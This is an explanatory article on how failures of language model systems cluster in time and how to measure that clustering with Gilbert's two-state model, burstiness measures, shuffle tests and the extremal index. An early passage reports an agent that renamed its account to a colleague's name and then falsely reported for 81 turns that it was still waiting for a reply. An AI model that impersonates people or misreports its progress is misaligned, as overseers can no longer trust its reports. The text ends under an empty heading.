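# Bursty failures in language model systems: how errors cluster in time and what that does to estimates that assume independent trials

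## Independent trials and bursts of failure

A language model system is a product built around a language model, such as a chat assistant or an agent that edits code by issuing commands and reading the results. Engineers usually express its reliability as a failure rate, the share of attempts that go wrong, and then assume that each attempt fails independently with that same probability. They use this assumption to estimate the wait for the first failure, the error bars on a test result, and the number of failures in a larger deployment. But real failures often come in bursts, which makes these estimates wrong by an amount that depends on what causes the bursts.

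The two invented logs below each show 60 requests to an assistant. A dot marks a request the assistant handled correctly, and an x marks a failure.

```
Log A   ...x......  ....x.....  .x........  ......x...  x.........  .....x....
Log B   ..........  ..........  ..xxxx....  ..........  ..........  xx........
```

Both logs contain six failures, a rate of 10%, and no average over the whole log can distinguish them because averages ignore order. The assistant's operator would still want to treat them differently. In log B, four of the six failures are immediately followed by another, while in log A none are. If each request had an independent 10% chance of failing, a run of four failures would appear in only about one in 200 logs of this length.

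Short runs are easy to over-read, however, because chance does not space failures evenly. If six failures are placed at random in 60 positions, at least two will be adjacent about 42% of the time. The pair at the end of log B is therefore weak evidence of clustering, while the run of four is fairly strong evidence.

### Trials, failure modes and independence

A trial is one unit of exposure in which a failure can occur. It may be a token (one of the word fragments a model writes in sequence), a step of an agent, a conversation turn, a task or a request. In the two logs it is a request. The choice of unit can determine whether failures appear as a burst. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague for the location of a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to that colleague's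 name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run contains a burst of 81 failures if each turn is a trial, but only one failure if the whole task is.

A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure with the same cause or the same fix, such as inventing a file path. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) assign two failures to different modes if different interventions remove them. They point out that published catalogues only approximate the underlying modes, since the number of categories depends on how finely the cataloguer sorts failures.

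The long-run failure rate, f, is the share of trials that fail over a very long period. The 10% failure rate in the two logs is an estimate of f.

Trials are independent if someone who knows the failure rate f exactly cannot predict the outcome of one trial any better by looking at the others. Someone who does not know f learns about it from every outcome, but this does not make the trials dependent. A burst is a run of failures much closer together than independent trials with the same long-run rate would produce.

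### What independence predicts

If each trial fails with probability f and the trials are independent, their success probabilities multiply, so the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − f)^n. With f at 1%, the chance of no failure in 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The first failure falls on trial t with probability (1 − f)^(t−1) × f, since t − 1 successes must come before it. Averaging t over these probabilities gives a mean wait of 1/f, here 100 trials. Waits vary widely, with half ending by trial 69 and about one in twenty lasting beyond trial 298.

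The wait is also memoryless. If the system has already completed m trials without a failure, the chance that it completes n more is (1 − f)^(m+n) / (1 − f)^m = (1 − f)^n, the same as for a system that has just started. After 500 trials without a failure, the expected wait is still 100 trials, and the next trial is no more or less likely to fail than the first was.

The Poisson process is the continuous-time version of this model. Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, define it as a process in which events occur at random, at a constant rate and independently of each other. If λ is the average number of events in some period, the chance of exactly k events is λ^k e^(−λ) / k!, and the chance of none is e^(−λ). An assistant that handles a steady 500 requests an hour and fails on 1% of them averages five failures an hour, and under this model fewer than one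 hour in a hundred passes without a failure. When failures are rare, the two models give nearly the same results. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of no failures in 100 requests is 0.99^100, or about 0.366, with independent trials and e^(−1), or about 0.368, with the Poisson process.

People apply the product formula at every scale. Arbuzov and colleagues cite its best-known use, the worry that a long text will almost certainly contain an error. If each token has error probability e, the chance that all n tokens are correct is (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. They reject the assumption that every token has the same error rate, arguing that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context and that these carry most of the risk.

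*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, shows how far the formula can miss. Each trial is one check on the agent's work, and each task has several checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks. If the checks had failed independently, it would have passed every check in 13.8% of the tasks, but it did so in 28.7%. The failures were concentrated in some of the tasks, so in this case dependence roughly doubled the share of tasks passed. Some tasks are harder than others for every model, which would produce clustering on its own, so *CLASHarness* recomputes the clustering within groups of similarly difficult tasks.

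### Three sources of clustering

Self-excitation means that a failure raises the chance of further failures. For example, a tool-using agent calls a function with a wrong argument, the surrounding software adds the failed call and the error message to the transcript, and the model reads the transcript and writes the same call again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this effect in six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of writing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the failure was in the transcript. Most of the rise came from the mere presence of the call's text, which the models tended to copy. These results don't establish the size of the effect in much larger models.

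The usual model of self-excitation is the Hawkes process, which Karsai and Jo write as λ(t) = ν + Σ φ(t − tᵢ). The event rate at time t is a background rate ν plus a contribution φ from each past event, which depends on how long ago that event happened. When φ is zero, the process is Poisson.

Shared state is a hidden condition that raises the failure rate of many trials at once, such as a faulty server or a bad version of the instructions that a company places in front of every conversation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the responses of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. The company's status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, dates one of them to 5 August–4 September. That bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and its impact grew from 29 August.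 Users' bad answers had a common cause and did not cause one another, so while that cause lasted, a failure for one person was evidence of trouble for others.

Uneven rates are the least visible of the three. Users, prompts or tasks have different failure rates, and nothing changes over time. Suppose 90% of an assistant's users have a failure rate of 1%, while the other 10%, who upload badly scanned forms, have a rate of 41%. If everyone sends equally many requests, the long-run rate is 5%. When one user's request fails, the chance that this user is among those with the scanned forms is 0.041 / 0.05, or 82%, so the same person's next request fails with probability 0.82 × 0.41 + 0.18 × 0.01, or about 34%. That is nearly seven times the average, even though the first failure does not make the second more likely. If we already knew this user's own rate, the first failure would not change our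 estimate for the next request. The dependence appears only when we pool all users under a single rate.

Whether uneven rates also produce visible runs depends on the order of the requests. If thousands of users' requests arrive thoroughly mixed, the pooled log looks like log A. If each user sends a dozen requests in a sitting, it looks more like log B. Test suites that repeat the same items behave like the second case. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents detect and recover from faults in their tools, ran the same 24 tasks across models, fault types and random seeds. The paper states that the trials are not independent and treats each task, with all its repetitions, as one unit when computing uncertainty.

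The same calculation used for the scanned forms applies to shared state, with bad hours in place of unlucky users. A log that records only successes and failures is therefore often not enough to tell the sources apart. The sources differ in whose next trial is more likely to fail, and for how long.

| Source | Whose next trial is likelier to fail | How long the raised risk lasts | What removes it |
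|---|---|---|---|
| Self-excitation | The same conversation or agent run | While the mistake stays in the model's input | Changing what the input contains after a failure |
| Shared state | Everyone whose requests meet the same condition | Until the condition ends | Rolling back a release, or routing around a server |
| Uneven rates | The same user, prompt or task | Indefinitely | Improving the system on that kind of request |

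A simple test based on the second column is to resend a failed request in a new conversation and, at the same moment, send unrelated requests from other accounts. If the unrelated requests also fail, that suggests shared state. If only the original request keeps failing, its own failure rate is probably high.

A repair can fail if it addresses the wrong source of clustering, as Gumaan's experiments show. Deleting the failed call from the transcript, so that the agent retried from a clean context, was the worst remedy tested for repetition and multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6. Deletion removed the self-excitation, but it also restored exactly the input that had produced the failure. That prompt had a very high failure rate of its own, because a model that always picks its most probable continuation produces the same call from the same input. Replacing the failed call with a short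 description of the error worked better and removed 76% of the failed call's effect on repetition. The input then differed from the one that had produced the failure, and it did not contain the failed call for the model to copy.

### Where the words come from

Burstiness is the degree to which events come in bursts separated by long quiet stretches. The word comes from network engineering, where it was in common use by 1993. That year, *On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic*, by Leland, Willinger and two colleagues, reported bursts at every time scale from milliseconds to hours in hundreds of millions of measurements of office network traffic. Traffic in their data typically became burstier as more machines shared a cable, whereas the Poisson-like models then in favour predicted that it would become smoother.

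Researchers applied the idea to human activity a decade later. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Barabási showed that people send several emails in quick succession and then none for a long time, and attributed this to people doing tasks in order of priority. In *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, Goh and Barabási then distinguished two sources of burstiness: very unequal gaps between events, and memory, meaning that the length of one gap helps predict the length of the next.

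Barabási found that human activity comes in bursts. People also send requests to an assistant in bursts, so failures will cluster in time even if every request fails independently. Counting the gap between failures in trials instead of minutes removes this source of clustering.

The idea of temporal locality comes from computer memory, which is divided into fixed-size blocks called pages. *Working Set Analytics* (Denning, 2021) gives a first-hand account of how engineers in the mid-1960s noticed that programs tend to reuse the pages they have just used. Les Belady of IBM reported this in 1966 as a "locality property", and Denning had independently reached a similar conclusion in late 1965. Applied to failures, temporal locality means that a failure mode that has just occurred tends to occur again soon. Denning came to think that gradual clustering in time described programs rather poorly,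 because they use one set of pages for a long phase and then switch abruptly to another. Failures that come from a shared state follow much the same pattern, starting and ending abruptly.

### Few kinds of failure, or failures close in time

Failures may concentrate in a few modes or in time. People often confuse these patterns because both make a log look repetitive, but either can occur without the other.

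This problem came up early in research on caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used items. *Temporal Locality in Web Request Streams* (Jin and Bestavros, 1999) contrasts two streams of document requests. In XAXBXCXDXEXF, document X keeps coming back because it is popular. In GGHHIIJJKKLL, no document is popular, but each returns immediately. Shuffling the requests destroys the pattern in the second stream, while X still returns often in the first. The same distinction matters for language models, where a failure mode can recur because it is common or because its occurrences cluster in time.

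A few popular files can account for most of the apparent locality in a request log. Feitelson (2014), in *Workload Modeling for Computer Systems Performance Evaluation*, used a day's log from a web server, with 25,430 requests for 1,680 files, to count how many different files came between one request for a file and the next request for it. With no locality, the average would be about half the number of files, roughly 840. In the real log it was 147. After a random shuffle, which removes every pattern in time, it was 174, so the order of the requests contributed only a little. Likewise, a frequent failure mode shows short gaps between occurrences in any log, bursty or not, which complicates the claim that clustering makes frequent failure modes appear sooner.

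Plenty of evidence shows that language model failures are concentrated in a few types, which is easy to confuse with clustering in time. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that two types of Python error account for 86% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The problems have no order in time, so the figure can't be used to tell whether failures come in bursts.

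*DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that records lessons after its mistakes. In a run of 500 tasks the agent failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures (81%) closely resembled at least one later failure. This shows that the agent's weaknesses persisted despite its recorded lessons, but it gives almost no information on whether similar failures came close together in time, because the count depends little on their order. If the failures fell into clean groups of mutually similar ones, every failure except the last in its group would have a later match. The 27 failures without a match would then be the last members of 27 groups, and any shuffle of the log would give 27 again. Real similarity scores do not sort failures quite so cleanly, so order could shift the count a little.

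Failures that belong to different modes by their symptoms can also occur in a tight burst. A faulty server might, within one hour, cut some answers short, corrupt the formatting of others and insert stray characters into the rest. A weekly tally by symptom would spread these failures over several rows, each with a slightly larger count than usual.

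## Measuring how clustered failures are

Telephone engineers faced the same problem on lines that carried binary data. Static or a switching fault tends to spoil several digits close together, and a model with independent errors cannot reproduce that. Gilbert (1960), in *Capacity of a Burst-Noise Channel*, proposed a model of a line with two hidden states. In the good state every digit arrives correctly. In the bad state each digit is right or wrong at random, because real bursts contain correct digits among the errors. After each digit the line has a small chance of switching state, so both states tend to persist. Elliott (1963), in *Estimates of Error Rates for Codes on Burst-Noise Channels*, reported that this model came close to the behaviour of certain telephone circuits.

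Gilbert's model is also a simple way to describe a language model system that occasionally has periods of more frequent failures, such as an assistant reached through a server that sometimes malfunctions. Each request is one trial.

### The two-state model

No requests fail in the good state, and half fail in the bad state. A bad spell lasts 20 requests on average, so it has a 0.05 chance of ending after each request. The long-run failure rate f is 1 in 1,000. These four values determine the rest of the model.

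Failures happen only in the bad state, where requests fail half the time, so f is half the share of requests that fall in the bad state. That share is therefore 0.002. Bad spells average 20 requests, so the good spells between them must average 9,980.

A failure means the system is in the bad state. With probability 0.95 it is still in that state at the next request, and requests in the bad state fail with probability 0.5. The probability of failing right after a failure is therefore 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, compared with 0.001 for independent trials with the same long-run failure rate.

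The gap between two failures is the number of requests from one to the next, so adjacent failures have a gap of 1. The gap is 1 with probability 0.475 and 2 with probability 0.475², or about 0.226. These probabilities add up to about 0.70, so the median gap is 2 requests. With independent trials, it would be 693.

The mean gap between failures is 1,000 requests in both logs, because each contains one failure per 1,000 requests. In the two-state model, almost no gaps are close to this mean. About 90.5% of gaps fall inside a single bad spell and average 1.9 requests, while the other 9.5% run from one spell to a later one and average about 10,500. A burst contains 10.5 failures on average. About one bad spell in 21 produces no failures, so it can't be detected from the log.

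Gilbert thought it reasonable to assume that bad spells arrive at random if the disturbances are unrelated to one another, but he admitted that he chose his assumption about how long they last only for mathematical convenience. He fitted the model to two of the noisiest circuits in a large measurement programme. On the long-distance circuit, the fit gave bad spells of about 29 digits with a 16% error rate inside them. On the local circuit, independent errors fitted the gaps between errors well, so some lines may be modelled adequately without a bad state.

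### What each measure captures

The table compares the two-state model with independent trials at the same long-run rate.

| Measure | Independent trials | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing right after a failure | 0.001 | 0.475 |
| Median gap (requests) | 693 | 2 |
| Coefficient of variation of gaps | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Burstiness parameter B | 0 | 0.63 |
| Autocorrelation, 1 request apart | 0 | 0.47 |
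| Autocorrelation, 10 requests apart | 0 | 0.30 |
| Variance-to-mean ratio, windows of 1,000 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Design effect | 1 | 19.9 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps, s, divided by their mean, m. Nearly all the spread in the model comes from the long gaps, which behave almost like memoryless waits. A memoryless wait with mean L has a mean square of 2L², so the mean square of all gaps is about 0.095 × 2 × 10,500², or 21 million. Subtracting the squared mean, 1 million, leaves a variance of about 20 million, so the standard deviation is about 4,460 and the coefficient is about 4.5.

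The burstiness parameter puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. Kim and Jo (2016) credit it to Goh and Barabási in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* and write it as B = (s − m) / (s + m), where s is the standard deviation of the gaps and m is their mean. Perfectly regular gaps give −1, a Poisson process gives 0, and extremely bursty sequences approach 1. For the model, B is (4,460 − 1,000) / (4,460 + 1,000), or 0.63.

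Both measures ignore the order of the gaps. Goh and Barabási rearranged the gaps of a Poisson sequence so that short ones tended to follow short ones. The rearranged sequence looks bursty, but every measure based on the distribution of gaps is unchanged. They therefore added a separate memory coefficient, which is the correlation between each gap and the next.

The two-state model is the opposite case, with strong clustering and a memory coefficient of zero. Failures occur only in the bad state, so the process starts afresh at each one and earlier gaps don't help predict the next. *The Binary Regenerative Channel* (1968) contrasts this with Elliott's generalization of the model, in which successive gaps do depend on each other. Elliott let the good state produce errors too, so a single error doesn't reveal which state the system is in. A real log can also combine strong clustering with almost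 no memory. Karsai and Jo analysed about 1.1 million edits by one Wikipedia editor and found a B of 0.914 with a memory coefficient of only 0.017.

Autocorrelation is calculated from the outcomes themselves, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests k apart. In the model, Gilbert's formula for the chance that both fail gives an autocorrelation of about 0.5 × 0.95^k, which halves roughly every 13 or 14 requests. Unlike B, autocorrelation shows how long the risk stays raised after a failure. When failures are rare, its value at lag k is almost exactly the extra chance of a failure k requests after another one.

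To compute the variance-to-mean ratio, an analyst cuts the log into windows of equal length, counts the failures in each, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson process, whatever the window length. For the two-state model, it rises from 4.7 for windows of 10 requests to 16 for 100 and 19.5 for 1,000, because a window shorter than a burst includes only part of it. Elliott took a similar approach in 1963, tabulating the chance of m errors in a block of n digits for lines that no simple model described.

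The design effect is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an estimated failure rate. For n independent trials with failure rate f, that variance is f(1 − f)/n. When trials are dependent and the log is much longer than any burst, the design effect is 1 plus twice the sum of the autocorrelations at all positive lags. In the model that sum is about 9.5, so the design effect is about 20. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 100,000 requests give about as precise an estimate of the failure rate as 5,000 independent ones would.

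The design effect is roughly the burst size averaged over failures instead of bursts, because large bursts add far more variance than small ones. In this model, the average failure belongs to a burst of 20, while the mean burst size is 10.5 failures. The design effect would be about 10.5 if every burst had that size. The mean burst size matters for a different quantity, the extremal index, which governs the wait for a first failure.

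When the gaps between failures are independent of one another, as they are here, the design effect for rare failures is close to the square of the gaps' coefficient of variation, which is 4.46² = 19.9. If the two values clearly differ in a long log, the design effect depends on the order of the gaps as well as their lengths.

### The shuffle test

Each of these measures has a theoretical value for independent trials, but a short log will deviate from that value by chance. A shuffle test shows how large such deviations tend to be by shuffling the outcomes, recomputing the measure, and repeating this perhaps 999 times. If the original log scores higher than all 999 shuffled copies, the chance of a result that extreme when order doesn't matter is 1 in 1,000. Shuffling preserves the number of failures, so the test does not require knowing the failure rate.

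Log B in the previous section had six failures in 60 requests, in a run of four and a run of two. Those runs contain four adjacent pairs of failures, whereas shuffled copies of the log average half a pair. Only about one in 6,700 of the possible arrangements has four or more pairs. That figure is weaker evidence of clustering if the measure was chosen after noticing the run, since almost any log looks odd by some measure.

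The shuffle test easily detects clustering in a long log from the two-state model. A million requests contain about 1,000 failures and about 475 adjacent pairs of failures, while a shuffled copy contains about one such pair. If an analyst instead shuffles the gaps between failures and leaves the outcomes inside each gap alone, a log from this model looks the same as before, because its gaps were already independent. That version of the test detects only dependence between gaps.

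Shuffling within parts of the log tests something different from shuffling all of it. In the earlier example, 90% of the assistant's users have a 1% failure rate and 10% have a 41% failure rate, and each user sends a dozen requests in a sitting. In the pooled log, a request that follows a failure by the same user fails 34% of the time. Shuffling all requests across all users lowers this to 5%, so the test shows strong clustering. If the analyst shuffles only the order of each user's own requests, the figure stays at about 34%, because every user keeps the same number of failures, and the test detects no clustering. Failures do lie close together in the log, but the order of a user's requests adds no information once we know how often that user fails.

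Neither test alone settles why failures cluster. Shuffling within users cannot detect an outage that lasts longer than a user's session, because all 12 requests fall inside it and their order carries no information. To look for a shared cause, an analyst can keep each user's log in order and shift its timestamps by a separate random amount. This preserves the patterns within each user's log and breaks only the alignment between users. If failures by different users coincide more often in the real logs than in the shifted ones, something affected those users at the same time. The shift should keep each user at the same time of day, or busy hours will look like a shared fault.

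To test whether failures of one mode cluster in time, an analyst can keep every failure in its place and shuffle only the mode labels. In the 500-task run of *DeepEdu-F*, for example, the analyst would measure the distance from each of the 142 failures to the next one of the same mode, before and after shuffling. The comparison would distinguish a mode that tends to recur soon after it appears from one that merely recurs.

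### Checks that fail together

Few studies of language model agents measure clustering against an explicit baseline. *CLASHarness* does, and it is one of the more careful ones. Its 600 tasks have 3,284 scored checks, about 5.5 per task. The baseline assumes that every check fails independently at the model's overall failure rate, so the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k of a task's m checks fail.

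Failures clustered systematically in 12 of the 15 models, which had fewer tasks with one to three failed checks than the formula predicts and more tasks with either none or at least four. The other three models tended in the same direction. The benchmark also reports overdispersion, which normally means the variance of the counts divided by the variance under independence. It ranged from 1.13 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 2.23 for Claude Opus 5. If the checks in a task always passed or failed together, this ratio would be at least the average number of checks per task, so the clustering is substantial but far from complete.

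To control for shared task difficulty, the researchers used a second measure, co-failure lift, which is the chance that a second check fails given that one has failed, relative to what independence would predict. For each model, they sorted the tasks into easy, middle and hard thirds by how the *other* models had done on them, so that the model's own bad luck on a task could not push that task into the hard third. They then recomputed the lift within each third.

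Controlling for task difficulty changes the lift considerably for some models. Over all tasks, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar lifts of 1.49 and 1.42. When tasks were split into thirds by difficulty, Claude Opus 5 kept a lift of 2.10 on easy tasks and 1.37 on middle ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 1.09 and 1.00. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent clustering came from differences in difficulty that all the models shared. Of the 15 models, 11 had a lift significantly above 1 on easy tasks. On hard tasks, nearly all had lifts between 0.99 and 1.06.

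*CLASHarness* interprets the low lift on hard tasks as a sign of gradual, independent mistakes. That seems too strong, because lift cannot exceed one divided by the failure rate. When four in five checks fail, the maximum is 1.25, so lift would be close to 1 even if failures were clustered. The main text also calls the groups short and long tasks, although the numbers match the difficulty groups in the appendix.

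The paper's explanation for the easy tasks is that an early error causes later ones. The measurement cannot establish this because it counts failures within a task and ignores their order. An agent that misreads the instructions at the start can fail several checks without any of those failures causing another.

### What distorts the measurements

Short logs understate burstiness. With n gaps, the coefficient of variation cannot exceed √(n − 1), a limit reached when one gap contains all the waiting and the rest are negligible. Ten gaps therefore cap B at 0.5, so a sample of ten gaps from the two-state model can never show its true value of 0.63. Log B has gaps of 1, 1, 1, 25 and 1, which give a B of 0.25 against a cap of 0.33. Kim and Jo saw the cap clearly in a year of posts by 5.5 million Twitter accounts, most of which posted little. They offer a corrected measure, in which r is the coefficient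 of variation and the log is treated as a loop so that n failures have n gaps:

A = (√(n+1) × r − √(n−1)) / ((√(n+1) − 2) × r + √(n−1))

This measure equals 0 for random timing and 1 for the most extreme clustering, regardless of the number of failures, so it can be used to compare a user with ten failures to one with a thousand. It does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only ten failures.

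Fitting the model takes even more data. Gilbert generated 500 digits from known settings, including a 0.25 chance of leaving the bad state, and tried to recover all three settings from short patterns of errors. The sample had 38 errors, one of his estimates rested on only ten observations, and the method returned a negative probability. When he fixed the error rate of the bad state at its true value, he estimated the chance of leaving that state at 0.21, fairly close to the true 0.25. The quality of the fit depends on the number of bad spells. In the two-state model, 100,000 requests contain about 100 failures but only about ten bad spells, so an estimate of how long spells last rests on roughly ten observations.

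Drift causes the opposite error, giving a large score to a log with no bursts. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of requests before a release and 0.2% after it, with equal traffic in both periods and independent requests within each. Over the whole log, the chance of failing right after a failure is 1.8% against an average of 1.1%, which hardly counts as a burst. But the variance-to-mean ratio is 1.7 for windows of 100 requests, 8.3 for 1,000 and 75 for 10,000. In the two-state model, the ratio levels off near 20 once windows are much longer than a bad spell. A ratio that keeps rising as windows lengthen indicates that the failure rate changes over periods longer than the windows. Shuffling the log only within each day or release preserves slow changes and tests for faster ones.

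Drift is a confounder for tests of whether errors cause further errors, but it may be the main thing to know for forecasting next month's failures.

A logging system can also create false bursts. If an assistant's failures are independent but its application, gateway and monitoring job each record every failure, the log will contain three records per failure. The variance-to-mean ratio of the window counts is then 3, B is about 0.38, and a shuffle test on the records will reject independence with great confidence. The squared coefficient of variation of the gaps is 5, which differs from the variance-to-mean ratio because the gaps follow a fixed pattern of two short and one long. This difference is a clue that records are duplicated. Merging records that share a request identifier before measuring anything removes the duplicates. Merging all failures that occur within a few minutes of one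 another is riskier, because it also deletes real bursts.

The hardest distinction to make is between self-excitation and uneven failure rates that look like it. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit could have confused the model. The drop could also occur because some files are harder to edit. Those files would supply most of the failed edits, so the attempts after a failure would be a harder sample. Wang and colleagues note more generally that errors are not assigned at random, so task difficulty may explain part of such associations.

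Comparing attempts on the same file removes the differences between files, just as the within-user shuffle removes the differences between users. This requires several attempts per file, and a log of outcomes still cannot rule out that the file became harder as the agent worked on it. Ruling that out requires an experiment that varies whether the model's input includes the earlier failure and keeps the rest of the task the same.

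## The wait for the first failure and for the next one

There is a good case that clustering makes frequent failure modes appear sooner. A mode that fails in runs leaves several examples close together, which a team notices more easily than single failures scattered over weeks. Runs often follow a trigger such as a release, when teams are looking hardest. The people whose requests set off the mode run into it repeatedly and are likely to complain. A team should therefore learn about its frequent modes well before 1/f trials, the average wait if trials are independent.

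Whether clustering makes a failure mode appear sooner depends on whether it raises the long-run failure rate or leaves it unchanged. It also depends on whether the wait is measured from an arbitrary moment, a failure or a trigger, and on whether a mode "appears" when it first fails or only when somebody has seen enough failures to act. If the long-run rate is fixed and the wait is measured from an arbitrary moment, the first failure comes later than it would if failures were independent.

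Common failure modes also tend to appear early whether or not their failures cluster. Arbuzov and colleagues describe common modes as easy to find and rare ones as hard to find. If discovery follows the logarithmic curve they propose, finding five more modes takes about 15 times as many observed failures. Their argument would be the same if the failures were shuffled, so it is not evidence that clustering has an effect. The claim tested here is about two modes with the same long-run failure rate, one clustered and one not. Each trial is one request unless stated otherwise.

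### Starting at an arbitrary moment

Logs A and B each contain six failures in 60 requests, so if each log is treated as a loop, the gaps between failures average 10 requests in both. The gaps are 11, 7, 15, 4, 15 and 8 requests in log A, and 1, 1, 1, 25, 1 and 31 in log B.

Suppose somebody starts watching at a random point. If the start falls immediately after a failure and the gap is g requests long, the wait is g. A start one request later gives a wait of g − 1, and the last possible start in the gap gives a wait of 1. The g starting points in that gap have waits that add up to g(g + 1)/2. Adding these totals over all the gaps and dividing by the number of starting points gives

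mean wait = E[gap²] / (2 × E[gap]) + 1/2

where E stands for the average over gaps. The mean wait is 6.3 requests in log A and 13.8 in log B. The extra half comes from counting whole requests, and it disappears if time is continuous.

This is the inspection paradox, also called the bus paradox. Long gaps raise the average wait because they take longer to sit through and because a random starting point is more likely to fall in one. The physicist Torahiko Terada noticed the effect on Tokyo's trams, as Masuda and Hiraoka (2020) recount in *Waiting-time paradox in 1922*, which translates his essay. On the evening of 19 June 1922 he recorded the times of trams near Jimbocho station. The 18 northbound trams on his list came 153 seconds apart on average. For a passenger arriving at random, the formula gives an average wait of 110 seconds, compared with 77 seconds if the trams had been evenly spaced.

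The formula can also be written as half the mean gap times (1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation of the gaps. Perfectly regular gaps have a CV of 0, so the mean wait is half the mean gap. Independent trials have a CV of about 1, so the mean wait is about equal to the mean gap. Burstier failures make the mean wait longer than the mean gap, with no upper limit. Masuda and Hiraoka give an example in which very long gaps are common enough to make the mean wait infinite, even though the mean gap is finite.

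In the two-state model with rare bad spells, the gaps between failures average 1,000 requests and have a CV² of 19.9. The mean wait from a random starting point is therefore 500 × 20.9, or about 10,500 requests, compared with 1,000 for independent trials. The wait is longer because almost every starting point lies in a good spell, and the next failure usually comes in the next bad one.

The difference matters most to a team deciding how long to watch for a failure mode. If trials are independent, 2,995 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Under the two-state model, the same chance requires about 31,400 requests, and a team that stopped after 2,995 consecutive requests would have only a 25% chance of seeing one.

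These figures are for consecutive requests, such as live traffic, where clustering delays the first failure. A reviewer who instead reads 2,995 requests drawn at random from a very large store of traces (the saved records of conversations and agent runs) has the full 95% chance of finding at least one failure, because those requests rarely come from the same bad spell.

In the two-state model, early successes also lower the hazard, which is the chance of failing at the next trial given no failure so far. The hazard falls from 1 in 1,000 at the first request to about 1 in 10,000 after ten successes, whereas with independent trials it stays at 1 in 1,000. Ten successes are strong evidence that the system is not currently in a bad spell, but they give very little information about whether another bad spell is coming.

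### The extremal index

The two-state model is only one way to produce bursts. For rare failures in general, a single number, the extremal index, corrects the wait calculated by assuming independent trials. Freitas, Freitas and Todd (2010), in *Extremal Index, Hitting Time Statistics and periodicity*, credit its formal definition to Leadbetter's 1983 work.

Let τ = n × f be the expected number of failures in n trials. If the trials are independent and failures are rare, the chance of seeing none is e^(−τ). If nearby trials are dependent but stretches of trials far apart are nearly independent, the chance becomes e^(−θτ), where θ, the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. The average number of failures in a burst is 1/θ.

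The correction works because seeing no failures is the same as seeing no bursts, and distinct bursts arrive almost independently. If bursts average 1/θ failures, there are θ × f bursts per trial. In the two-state model a burst averages 10.5 failures, so θ is about 0.095 and there is one burst every 10,500 requests. Dividing any waiting time that assumes independent trials by θ gives the corrected one. For a 95% chance of a first failure, the corrected wait is 2,995 / 0.095, or about 31,500 requests, which is close to the exact figure.

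The same index describes the wait for the next failure. Freitas and colleagues show that, when failures are rare, the next one follows almost at once with probability 1 − θ. With probability θ, the wait is memoryless and averages 1/θ times the usual 1/f. The mean gap is therefore exactly 1/f, as it must be by Kac's lemma, which states that the mean time from one occurrence of an event to the next is one divided by its long-run rate, however the occurrences are arranged. Clustering shortens most gaps and lengthens a few without changing the average.

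An analyst can estimate the index from a log by dividing the number of bursts by the number of failures, but this needs a rule for when a burst ends. In *A Model for Space-Correlated Failures in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Gallet, Yigitbasi and colleagues grouped failure records from 15 systems, each made up of many networked machines. They opened a group at the first failure and added every failure within a set number of seconds of it. As they widened this window, the number of groups fell quickly and then levelled off, and they chose a window near that point. It was between 80 and 250 seconds in the seven systems where groups of two or more failures caused most of the downtime. They rejected dividing time into fixed blocks, which splits bursts at the boundaries, and chaining each failure to the next one nearby, which can produce a group that never ends.

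It is tempting to use a simpler quantity, the chance r that the trial right after a failure also fails. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model by Klotz in which each outcome depends only on the one before. The chance of n successes in a row is then

(1 − f) × (1 − (1 − r) × f / (1 − f))^(n−1)

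For the two-state model, f is 0.001 and r is 0.475, so the formula gives a mean wait of about 1,900 requests, but the true mean is 10,500. The formula's figure is too low because a single success ends a burst in the Klotz model. In the two-state model, half the requests in a bad spell succeed, so the formula treats one long burst as several short ones.

Clustering can also make a rarer failure mode appear before a more common one. Suppose one mode follows the two-state model, and another is five times rarer and occurs independently on 1 request in 5,000. Someone who starts watching at a random moment will see the rarer mode first about two times in three. An early list of failures can therefore omit a common mode that comes in bursts.

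The correction does not work when trials far apart remain dependent. A user who uploads badly scanned forms every day has a high failure rate on the thousandth request as well as the first, so no single index describes the waits in a population that mixes such users with others.

The comparisons so far have held the long-run rate fixed. With self-excitation, we can instead hold the background rate fixed and add the triggered failures to it. Suppose an agent starting a new task fails spontaneously on 1 step in 200, and each failure triggers half a further failure on average. Bursts then average two failures, and over a very long run the agent fails on 1 step in 100. The average wait for the first failure is still 200 steps, because there is no earlier failure to trigger it. An estimate from the long-run rate would give 100 steps. In this comparison, clustering leaves the wait for the first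 failure unchanged, but makes the second come sooner and increases the total.

### When failures come sooner

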